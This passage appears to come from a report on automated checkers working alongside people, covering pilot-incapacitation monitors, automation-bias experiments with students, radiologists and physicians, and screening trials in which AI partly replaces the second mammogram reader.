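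But at 1,000 feet it's too late to rescue the approach, and the pilot has to go around. An accurate prediction could come early enough to avoid that. The pilots thought even an alert at four miles was too late. One said an alert at that distance was more of a preparation for a go-around, and another wanted it at six miles, where they would have another 1,000 feet of height to change something.

The pilots also wanted the message to name the problem. One pilot estimated that working out what was wrong would take three more seconds if the display showed only "STABILIZE". A false alert at a busy moment could be worse, because the pilot might search for a fault that does not exist and let something else drift out of limits. After a late alert, a pilot might be tempted to believe the approach could still be saved.

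The single correct alert came on the only approach that ended in a go-around. The pilot was already moving towards that decision but said the assistant helped to confirm it and carry it out. This is useful because hesitation is a large part of the problem, but it is much less than catching an error the pilot had missed.

More surprisingly, pilots rated their own awareness of the situation higher with the assistant on (9.6 out of 11) than with it off (8.2). The ratings come from only four pilots, and the assistant displayed at most two messages in the whole experiment, so it can hardly have given them much information. They may have taken its silence to mean that the approach was going well, but it was also silent on seven of the eight unstable approaches.

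### A sleeping or sick pilot

Human colleagues can be slow to notice subtle incapacitation. In a 1971 study of simulated cases by Harper, Kidera and Cullen, cited by Rutten and colleagues, they took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to detect it, and a minute and a half on average. In cruise, a machine that took two minutes would be roughly as good as a colleague. On final approach, where an airliner typically descends about 700 feet a minute, both would be too slow without the deliberate challenges that crews make at that stage.

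The simplest monitors measure the time since a pilot last touched a control. Boeing's Crew Alertness Monitor tracks use of the switches on the autopilot panel, the flight computer and the radio, and displays "PILOT RESPONSE" when too much time has passed. The message does not appear below 20,000 feet, during a climb or with the flaps out. The monitor therefore gives no warning in the minutes near the ground that are critical under the 1 per cent rule, but it does cover cruise, when a pilot in extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) would be alone.

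A similar device for Airbus aircraft showed a visual alert after a set period without activity and sounded an alarm a minute later. A trial with 28 pilots on 28 flights found that control inputs alone were not enough to judge fatigue, and that the device might also need to measure something like eye movements. This is plausible because an alert pilot may have no reason to touch anything on a quiet night over the ocean, and a drowsy pilot can still press a familiar button out of habit.

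Sensors that monitor the pilot's body can detect signs of sleep in someone who has just pressed a button, but these signs are hard to measure in a cockpit. Rutten and colleagues find a practical weakness in each type of sensor. Chest electrodes give the best heart signal, but moving or even talking can disturb it. A wristband is more comfortable but less accurate, and it works properly only if the strap is neither too loose nor too tight. Cameras can't track the eyes when the pilot turns away, and sunglasses or changing light can disrupt tracking. Head electrodes can distinguish concentration from sleep, but electromagnetic fields interfere with them. A disturbed heart signal can trigger the same alarm as a missing heartbeat. Rutten and colleagues conclude that no single instrument can detect every kind of incapacitation.

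Because of these weaknesses, designers have to choose between false alarms and late ones. Suppose a camera checks every ten seconds whether the pilot's eyes are closed, and wrongly reports that they are in 1 per cent of checks on an alert pilot. If a single positive check set off the alarm, there would be three or four false alarms an hour. Requiring three positive checks in a row would cut this to about one in 2,800 hours and would delay a true alarm by only 20 seconds.

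That calculation assumes that the camera's errors are unrelated. If sunglasses or low sun cause them, one wrong check makes the next more likely to be wrong. Suppose half of all wrong checks are followed by another. The rule of three would then produce a false alarm roughly every two hours, and reducing that to one in 2,800 hours would take 13 or 14 positive checks in a row, or about two minutes. Adding a second kind of sensor, such as a wristband, may shorten that time because sunlight does not affect a pulse.

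Rutten and colleagues asked European pilots what had made them doubt a colleague's fitness, and the answers indicate what a sensor would have to recognise. Closed eyes were mentioned by 3,369 pilots and yawning by 2,427, and a camera could detect both. A colleague's failure to respond, mentioned by 2,060, could be tested by a machine that prompts the pilot for a reply. But 1,943 mentioned inappropriate actions or reactions, and 1,042 mentioned irrational professional behaviour. To recognise these, a monitor has to work out what the flight required at that moment, so it needs much the same abilities as a machine that checks the pilot's work.

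Many sick pilots don't need a detector because they can call the resting colleague themselves. This is usually true of food poisoning, and stomach illness was the second most common problem in the survey, after fatigue. The detector matters most for pilots who cannot report their own condition, above all those who have fallen asleep. Pilots reported taking over from a totally incapacitated colleague about once every 10,000 flight hours, more than 200 times the recorded rate of medical incapacitation. Some of this difference may come from the survey's weaknesses, but sleep probably explains a good part of it. Rutten and colleagues therefore want incapacitation detection for eMCO to include severe fatigue.

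European data-protection rules and national laws on medical confidentiality may prevent airlines from monitoring pilots' vital signs, even with sensors that work, and pilots may refuse to wear the equipment. Faber judged people better suited than machines to detecting incapacitation and taking over smoothly, and proposed a redesigned single-pilot cockpit intended to eliminate the problem of setting an alarm threshold.

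### Where the written standard runs out

An automated monitor is most likely to catch an error when software can compare what happened with a correct answer that someone has already written down. For example, a handbook gives the position of each switch, a clearance gives the altitude, and an airline's rules give the maximum speed at 1,000 feet. A hospital camera that read the label on a drug vial could compare it with the prescription, but it would not catch a prescription for the wrong drug.

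Air traffic control has errors of both kinds. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, adapted British controllers' basic training course to assess AI controllers. Aircraft in the exercises must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, which a program can check continuously. But the course also teaches trainees to arrange traffic so that it would stay separated without further instructions. Instructors watch how well a candidate does this, grade each area of competence on a four-point scale and write a report. There is no fixed pass mark, so an assessor decides from the reports.

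A monitor that questioned a pilot's decisions would have the same difficulty. Lisbon's closure was stated in a written notice, but whether to wake a resting captain for a sick passenger is a matter of judgement, and two good pilots may disagree about it. If the monitor alerted the pilot whenever a decision differed from its own recommendation, many of its alerts would concern sound decisions, but if it flagged only broken rules, it would miss some of the worst decisions. A language model can set out the considerations on each side, but the tests so far do not measure whether that leads to better decisions.

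Unannounced faults cause trouble for a different reason, which is that engineers cannot write a rule for a fault nobody has imagined. They can write one for an autopilot that fails to level off, because the selected altitude is available for comparison. A learned detector might notice something unusual, but the approach assistant lost most of its sensitivity when only the airline and aircraft changed. A detector's past results are the least reliable guide to how it will perform in unusual conditions, which is when it would be most useful.

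Even a monitor that compares data perfectly can miss an error if the data are false. In GPS spoofing, a transmitter broadcasts fake satellite signals that make an aircraft's receiver calculate the wrong position. If the autopilot, the map and the monitor all use that position, they will agree while the aircraft drifts off its route. The positions that aircraft broadcast to each other usually come from satellite navigation too, so an assistant like the one Garib and colleagues tested could receive the same false position from another aircraft. Its cameras would be more useful, at least in clear weather. DeepSeek-V4-Pro received a genuine fire warning and explained it away, whereas a spoofed crew may see only normal displays. To catch the error, the monitor needs a source that the false signal does not affect, such as ground radar, a radio beacon or the aircraft's own motion sensors.

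## Experiments on people who work with an automated checker

A person may check less carefully when a machine is also checking. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the machine raises no alert and the person misses a detectable problem, as when a pilot overlooks a falling airspeed because no warning has sounded. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong alert or instruction although other information contradicts it, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning, without looking at the engine's other instruments.

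Errors of omission are hard to identify on real flights. The pilots Berman observed sometimes made the 1,000-foot callout only after the altitude alerter had chimed, so they may have been relying on it. But nobody knows how often the same pilots would have been late without it. Finding out requires an experiment that compares people who have the machine with people who don't.

### Watching gauges with and without an aid

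The psychologist Linda Skitka describes such an experiment with 80 students in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone, or a marker on the map went by, the student had to press the matching button.

Half of the students also had an aid, which announced these events on the screen and told them what to do. Skitka's team warned these students that the aid could miss events and give wrong instructions, whereas the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The table shows the average number of events each group got right, calculated from Skitka's error rates and totals.

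| Events | Right with the aid | Right without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was correct | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of them. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of the six, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

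The aid still improved the overall score because it was usually right. Based on these figures, it would stop helping once it failed on about one event in five, assuming people trusted it just as much. That calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but in a cockpit, the few events that a monitor misses may well be the unusual and dangerous ones.

The aid alone would have scored 88, so adding a person raised the score by less than one event. The students corrected or made up for between five and six of the aid's 12 failures, but they also made five errors on events the aid got right. Gaube, Langer and colleagues discuss this problem in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI. Skitka's students achieved almost none of what the framework calls "synergy", the most demanding form of oversight, in which people follow the machine when it is right and overrule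 it when it is wrong, so that the two together do better than either alone.

Too much trust in the aid does not explain these errors. On average, the students thought it announced 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent, yet they still failed to look at the gauges. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds, and those who thought it often gave wrong instructions made fewer. Using the aid did not noticeably free the students' attention for other work, since they were no better with the joystick and found the task just as hard.

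### Whether a second person protects against a faulty machine

Skitka's team then tested whether a colleague would help, in a 2000 paper, *Automation bias and errors*. They gave the same kind of task and a similar aid to 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" used the joystick and pressed all the buttons, while the "co-pilot" worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for radio and navigation duties. The researchers told both students that they were responsible for watching the gauges and map.

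The second person made no significant difference. Across individuals and pairs, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If the two people in a pair had missed events independently, pairs would have missed fewer than half as many as individuals. The experiment was large enough to detect a benefit of that size, but it could easily have failed to detect a small one. In THERP's terms, the result looks more like complete dependence than independence.

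One reason may be that the same silence reassured both people. Another may be social loafing, the tendency to try less hard when others share the work. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. The multiplication problems must also have taken some of the co-pilots' attention, as radio calls do in a real cockpit.

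These pairs were students with a few minutes of practice and no callouts or other procedures for checking together. A parallel NASA simulation also found automation bias in two-person crews of trained pilots, but it included no lone pilots for comparison. So we don't know how much a trained colleague helps when the monitor fails. The student experiment counts against the idea that a second pilot will naturally make up for a monitor's gaps. But it gives little support for removing that pilot, since students working alone made just as many errors. It also did not test whether a second person catches the first person's own slips.

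### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Professionals might resist a machine's mistakes better than students. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 27 radiologists. Each rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

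| Experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these images wrong. The experiment compared correct suggestions with incorrect ones and had no unaided readings, so part of the gap may come from the correct suggestions helping readers. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, adds that real systems err far less often and that these readings had no consequences for patients. The effect in a clinic could be smaller. But a reader who rarely sees the software make a mistake has even less reason to look for one.

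Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used a commercial AI product and its real errors. Ten readers from England's NHS breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided, then read them again six weeks later with the software marking suspicious areas. The set included 14 cancers that the software did not mark. On these, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the software.

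This comes close to directly measuring how much the readers' errors depended on the software's. When the readers worked independently, they missed about 29 per cent of the cancers that the software missed. When they could see that the software had marked nothing, they missed about 61 per cent. The readers, images and software were the same, and the main change was that the readers saw the software's output before deciding. A machine with the same test scores can therefore add much less safety as an aid than as an independent second checker.

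False marks did not mislead the readers in the same way. On normal mammograms that the software had wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such image, on which six of the ten readers marked a harmless area when working unaided but only two did so with the software, even though it displayed three marks. Those marks scored only 10 to 35 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers. Readers recalled fewer women in both groups of cases, so some of the lost sensitivity may reflect a general reluctance to recall in the second round.

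On the cancers that the software missed, eye-tracking recorded only a small drop in readers' fixations, from 0.47 to 0.44 a second. The drop is too small to show that readers had stopped searching, and they may have seen the suspicious area and judged it differently.

Marks direct people's attention, so correct marks can help and missing marks do harm. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) reports a study in which AI support made radiologists more accurate and drew more of their attention to suspicious areas, which helps when the cancer is in one of those areas.

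### Doctors advised by language models

A reader can check a mark on an image by looking at the marked spot, but checking a language model's diagnosis and reasons can take as much thought as making the diagnosis. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92. The physicians evidently rejected, overlooked or never asked for much of the useful information the model could have provided, although the trial did not establish which.

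People can also accept too much of an automated checker's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. All could choose to consult a language model, but for half of them its advice contained serious errors in three of the six cases. Sánchez reports that those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The course did not make them immune to the model's errors. It may still have helped, but the trial could not test this because it had no untrained group.

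A doctor may read an image correctly and still act on an AI's mistake. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a simulation with trainee doctors reading breast images. In 19.4 per cent of the cases they had classified correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate. A wrong classification with the right management occurred in only 4.3 per cent of evaluations. A hospital that audited only the classifications would miss these management errors.

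People also follow bad advice from each other. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. The captain who accepted the first officer's wrong altitude made much the same error. Deference therefore already exists in the cockpit, and replacing a colleague with a machine changes which errors people defer to.

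### False alarms and long watches

Too many false alarms cause the opposite problem, because people start to ignore true alerts as well. Sánchez describes a commercial system that hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. If staff acted on half of the alerts, and could not tell which were real, the system would prompt action in only about one sepsis case in six.

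The staff were unlikely to discover this themselves, because they saw alerts one patient at a time and had nothing to count when a patient never triggered one. They could therefore trust the system too much or too little for years.

A Swedish screening trial of about 55,000 women, in which software served as a third reader alongside two radiologists, measured how willing doctors were to act on the software's alerts. According to the trade outlet DOTmed, clinicians recalled 4.6 per cent of the women flagged only by the software, compared with 14.2 per cent of those flagged by only one radiologist, even though the software identified cancer at a higher rate. In both cases one of the three readers had raised a concern, so the number of votes does not explain the difference. Perhaps a radiologist can argue for a suspicion in a way that software cannot. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography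 AI software?* reports that the researchers thought this behaviour might reduce the benefit of AI in screening.

Alerts also take time to review. In the study by Taib and colleagues, the median reading took 25 seconds when the software showed no marks and 34 seconds when it showed four or more. Neither screening study varied the false-alarm rate, so they do not show how quickly people stop responding as that rate rises.

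Long periods without alerts also reduce attention. In Skitka's first experiment, an event occurred about every 40 seconds, and students worked for a little over an hour with a break halfway through. Even at that pace, students with the aid stopped watching the gauges closely. A pilot alone in cruise may fly for hours before anything goes wrong, and the captains in Munich who flew alone while a colleague slept were very bored. The experiment probably understates how much attention would decline in those conditions.

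### Skill after the machine is switched off

The experiments so far tested people working with a machine that was wrong. A person who must take over when the machine fails also needs to be able to work without it. The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Software can mark possible growths on the live video. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

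In a 2025 paper that Sánchez appraises, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after it. The 19 doctors were all experienced. Their detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association remained after adjustment for other factors.

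Nobody assigned examinations to the two periods at random, so the fall may have other causes. Patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas, or the detection rate may already have been declining. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have searched less carefully because they had grown used to the marks, a habit that would be easier to reverse. Sánchez searched in August 2026 and found no other study that measured doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI. The result is concerning, but it needs repeating with a control group that never receives the software.

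Even if the whole fall is real, patients could still benefit overall. In two randomised trials, the software raised detection rates by about 9 and 14 percentage points while it was running. If rates fall by 6 points when it is off, there would still be a net gain as long as doctors used the software in more than about 40 per cent of examinations. This calculation is rough because the figures come from different hospitals. A person serving as a backup must meet a stricter standard, because they have to perform well when the machine is unavailable.

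### Countermeasures

A common proposal is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan tested this in a study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30 per cent of the AI's ratings by one category. The radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36.1 per cent of the altered cases when they saw the AI's rating first, and abandoned a correct decision for a wrong one in 33.9 per cent when they decided before seeing it. Deciding first hardly helped, and even the two most experienced readers changed their minds in 28.3 per cent of these cases.

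Having people answer before they see the machine's answer probably matters more if they cannot revise their own afterwards. A clinic could record the first reader's opinion and send any disagreement to a third reader, so that the machine's rating would not replace the human one unnoticed. A pilot diverting in cruise could likewise enter a choice of airport before the assistant shows its own, though this would take too long in an engine fire.

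In the Milan study, showing radiologists how the AI reached its answer helped more. When they saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI, their share of wrong decisions fell to 17.8 per cent if the AI's rating came first and 17.2 per cent if they decided first. But the round with heatmaps came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. If the team altered the ratings but not the heatmaps, a mismatch between the two may also have exposed the planted errors. A genuine AI error might not produce such a mismatch. Sánchez warns that explanations can make people trust a system more without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

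There is also some evidence that showing users the AI's uncertainty helps. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. The researchers had planted serious errors in its advice on three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light with a score for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light may work less well on errors the model makes on its own, because the other three models may make the same ones.

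Telling people to check did little by itself in Skitka's second experiment. Participants who were told they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those told they must verify followed 3.31, and those also told about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes followed 2.59. Only this last group did significantly better than the others. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect.

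None of this training reduced errors of omission. Heatmaps and traffic lights may not help either, because people need a reason to look at them, and when the machine misses something, no alert prompts people to doubt it. A display could at least distinguish between "checked and normal" and "unable to check". Designers can also make the machine more likely to raise an alert. Yan Chen and colleagues, who ran the eye-tracking study, recommend setting AI thresholds to minimise missed cancers, because readers seem able to dismiss some false marks, but they warn that more marks would slow reading.

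Another approach is to plant known errors so that people meet failures more often. The US Airways instructors did this in the simulator with some success. A screening clinic could do it during ordinary work by adding an image that shows a known cancer, with the software's marks removed, and telling the reader afterwards. An airline can safely do so only in a simulator, where pilots already expect trouble. The Milan researchers suggest related training that uses cases where the human and the AI disagreed.

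The Polish result suggests that regular practice without the aid, the obvious remedy for lost skill, may not be enough on its own. Those 19 doctors did an average of about 34 unaided examinations each in the three months after the software arrived, and their detection rate still fell. They may have needed feedback on what they missed, which an unaided examination doesn't provide. To test this, researchers could have two groups of doctors do the same number of unaided examinations, with a colleague or the software reviewing the recordings afterwards for only one group.

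## Trials of AI in place of the second reader of mammograms

The experiments on misleading AI suggestions used small sets of images with unusually many errors. To learn whether AI can replace a second person's check in daily work, researchers have to test the person and the AI together in that work and count the errors they miss. They have done this most thoroughly in breast screening, with hundreds of thousands of women.

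### How double reading works

In double reading, two radiologists examine the same X-ray images and each decides whether anything looks suspicious. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, describe the procedure at a Stockholm hospital. Neither radiologist sees the other's opinion. If both judge the images normal, the woman gets a negative result. If either sees something suspicious, two radiologists, not necessarily the same two, discuss the images and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. In the study, two radiologists flagged 7.4 per cent of women between them, 2.9 per cent were recalled after discussion, and 0.45 per cent turned out to have cancer.

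British clinics call the discussion "arbitration". Some arbitrate only disagreements, while others arbitrate every case that either reader flags. The two readings are also less independent than in Stockholm. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) covers five British services, and in four of them the second reader could see the first reader's decision.

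When both readers pass an image, the woman has no further tests, so nobody finds out at the time whether they missed a cancer. The evidence comes later from interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. Not all interval cancers result from reading errors. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists found visible signs in 31 per cent and nothing in the rest. Even a perfect reader might therefore prevent only about a third of interval cancers.

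Counting the cancers found at screening is not enough to judge a reader, because a more sensitive reader may find additional slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed anyone while still missing the dangerous ones. If finding the additional cancers early helps, interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, should eventually become less common.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI, the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening, took place at four Swedish sites. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its main results for 105,915 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. In the AI group, software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*,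 one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

About 90 per cent of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Every 100 examinations therefore took about 110 readings instead of 200, which explains why the reading workload fell by 44 per cent. The table combines the trial's published rates with counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

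| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main test was whether AI-supported reading was non-inferior to double reading. To meet the criterion, which the researchers set in advance, the trial had to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20 per cent higher with AI-supported reading. The observed ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit was just below 1.20, so AI-supported reading met the criterion.

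Given this result, AI-supported reading could be better, the same or somewhat worse. At the upper end of the confidence interval, it would lead to about one extra interval cancer for every 3,000 women screened. At the lower end, it would prevent about one for every 1,600. The 12 per cent reduction in interval cancers that ecancer reports is a difference of 11 cases, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present them only as descriptive findings.

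The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031), but the figure should be interpreted with care. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers diagnosed at screening or within two years that screening caught. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. The control group probably had some of the missing 65 cancers too, but they had not yet caused symptoms, and later screening may reveal them. Others may never have gone on to cause symptoms. The gain in sensitivity held for invasive cancers but not for in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, so the extra cancers detected were probably not mostly harmless.

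MASAI's results include any harm from radiologists trusting the software too much. If a reader overlooked a cancer because the software had not marked it, and the cancer later caused symptoms, it would be counted among the 82 interval cancers. But the trial had no group in which a single radiologist read without AI, or in which two radiologists read every mammogram with it. It therefore can't show how much of the result was due to the software, or whether a second radiologist would have added anything.

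The trial supports removing the second radiologist from most examinations, at least with the software it used, one type of X-ray machine and moderately to highly experienced radiologists. Jessie Gommers correctly told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", because at least one radiologist still read every examination.

### The same images read three ways

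ScreenTrustCAD, the study by Dembrower and colleagues, used AI as an independent reader. Two radiologists and the software each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing the others' results. If any of the three flagged an examination, it went to the usual discussion, where the radiologists could see the software's marks. The researchers could then work out which cancers each combination of readers would have found.

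| Readers | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing the second radiologist with AI would have found 19 cancers that only the software flagged and missed 8 that only the second radiologist flagged, a net gain of 11 cancers, or 4 per cent. The software marked the right place in all 19. It missed 23 cancers that at least one radiologist caught, but the first radiologist had flagged 15 of these. All three readers together found the most cancers, because the second radiologist still caught some that the other two missed.

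The results in the row for AI alone still depended on people, because the software acted as a filter for human readers. It would have decided which 94 per cent of women received no further attention, but radiologists discussed every woman it flagged and rejected nearly three-quarters of its flags.

In the Swedish trial mentioned earlier, doctors seldom recalled women whom only the software had flagged. The doctors knew that two human readers had found nothing, and Dembrower and colleagues think this made them more likely to dismiss the flag. If AI had replaced one of those readers, only one person would have judged the image normal, and the discussion might have led to more recalls and perhaps more cancers found. The study also cannot compare interval cancers between combinations of readers, because all three readers examined every woman's mammogram.

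The study's non-inferiority margin was a 15 per cent relative reduction in detected cancers. The researchers chose it because the least sensitive quarter of radiologists in an earlier study had 15 per cent lower sensitivity than the most sensitive quarter. An arrangement within the margin would therefore reduce cancer detection by no more than being assigned a less sensitive radiologist already can.

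### When people overrule the machine

A second checker improves safety only if someone acts on what it finds. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using old mammograms of 45,602 women from two British centres. They replaced the second reader's decision with that of Google's software, then had 22 professionals, working in pairs, arbitrate the cases as they would in a clinic. The women's records showed who had developed cancer in the 39 months after their mammograms.

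Among these women were 371 whose cancer appeared between screenings or at the next one. One human reader with AI flagged 124 of these cancers, and the two original human readers flagged 51. After arbitration, 31 of the cancers flagged with AI and 21 of those flagged by the two readers were still flagged, so most of the advantage of using AI disappeared when people decided which warnings to accept. Overall, one reader with AI found 356 of 723 cancers and two readers found 347, and the arrangement with AI met the test of non-inferiority.

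The arbitrators overruled the software in 93 cases where it had correctly recommended a recall. They often had good reason to doubt it. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of these cases. The software had marked only the wrong place in 36 of those 84, and the right place along with others in another 20. Arbitrators also rightly rejected its recommendation to recall 2,307 women who did not have cancer. To accept the 93 correct recommendations without most of the false ones, they would have needed a way to tell them apart.

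Some of the difficulty arose because Google's software analysed only the current mammograms, while radiologists also use earlier ones to see whether a suspicious area has changed. About three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier images available. An area that looks the same as it did three years ago is usually harmless, so the arbitrators may have trusted that comparison over the software's assessment.

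Results from before arbitration can therefore make AI look much better than it will be in practice. In their companion study of 115,973 women, Kelly and colleagues found that a human paired with AI flagged 231 cancers that two humans missed, and missed only 40 that two humans flagged. But these figures are from before arbitration, so they include warnings that arbitrators might well dismiss.

Extra arbitration also offset some of the labour that AI saved. In the study by Warren and colleagues, arbitrations rose by 22 per cent at one centre and more than doubled at the other, which had previously arbitrated only disagreements. If each arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time still falls by about 40 per cent.

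de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, report a live test in Aberdeen called GEMINI. Two people read the mammograms of 10,889 women in the usual way and found 106 cancers. The software then flagged another 1,345 women whom they had not recalled. Reviewers recalled 55 of these women, and 11 had cancer. The most common reason for dismissing a flag was that nothing had changed since the previous mammogram. Nobody yet knows how many dismissed flags were correct, because the study has no data on interval cancers so far.

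The Aberdeen team also simulated a more cautious way of saving labour. The AI would replace the second reader only when its result matched the first reader's decision not to recall the woman. If either the first reader or the AI flagged the images, a second human would read them as before. This would have cut human readings by 37 per cent without missing any of the 106 cancers, though full replacement would have saved more labour.

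### Keeping both readers, or neither

Germany's PRAIM study kept both radiologists and gave them AI software as an aid. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used AI to read the images with 201,079 for whom neither did. The software labelled more than half of all examinations as normal. Its "safety net" alerted radiologists when they had judged an examination normal that the software had rated highly suspicious.

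After statistical adjustment, the AI group had 6.7 detected cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 5.7. The AI group also had a slightly lower recall rate. More than half of the difference in detection came from in situ cancers. For invasive cancers, the rates were 5.2 per 1,000 in the AI group and 4.8 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. The study has not yet reported interval cancers, so it is unclear how much the extra detections benefit women.

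The adjustment matters because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI. Some used the AI viewer to read the examinations labelled normal, then switched to other software for the rest. This left more of the likely cancers in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues weighted the data to correct for this and obtained similar results with several other methods, but the evidence is still weaker than that from MASAI, which used random assignment.

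The software's safety net displayed 2,233 warnings, each after the radiologist had made a decision. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of these cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues describe these as cancers that radiologists would otherwise have missed. That may overstate the software's contribution, since a second radiologist read every examination and could have caught some of these cancers.

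Among examinations that the software labelled normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in the AI group (1.3 per 10,000 such examinations) and 25 in the smaller control group (2.3 per 10,000). The difference is borderline statistically significant, and the groups were not randomly assigned, but one would expect it if the label "normal" made some radiologists look less carefully. Radiologists also read these examinations faster, in 39 seconds on average compared with 67 for other examinations.

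The 45 cancers in both groups were 1.6 per cent of the cancers found in the study. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* gives a similar figure for Norway, where 1.8 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found were in the 70 per cent of examinations with the lowest AI scores. A service that left those examinations unread would find about 1.8 per cent fewer cancers, unless better detection elsewhere offset the loss.

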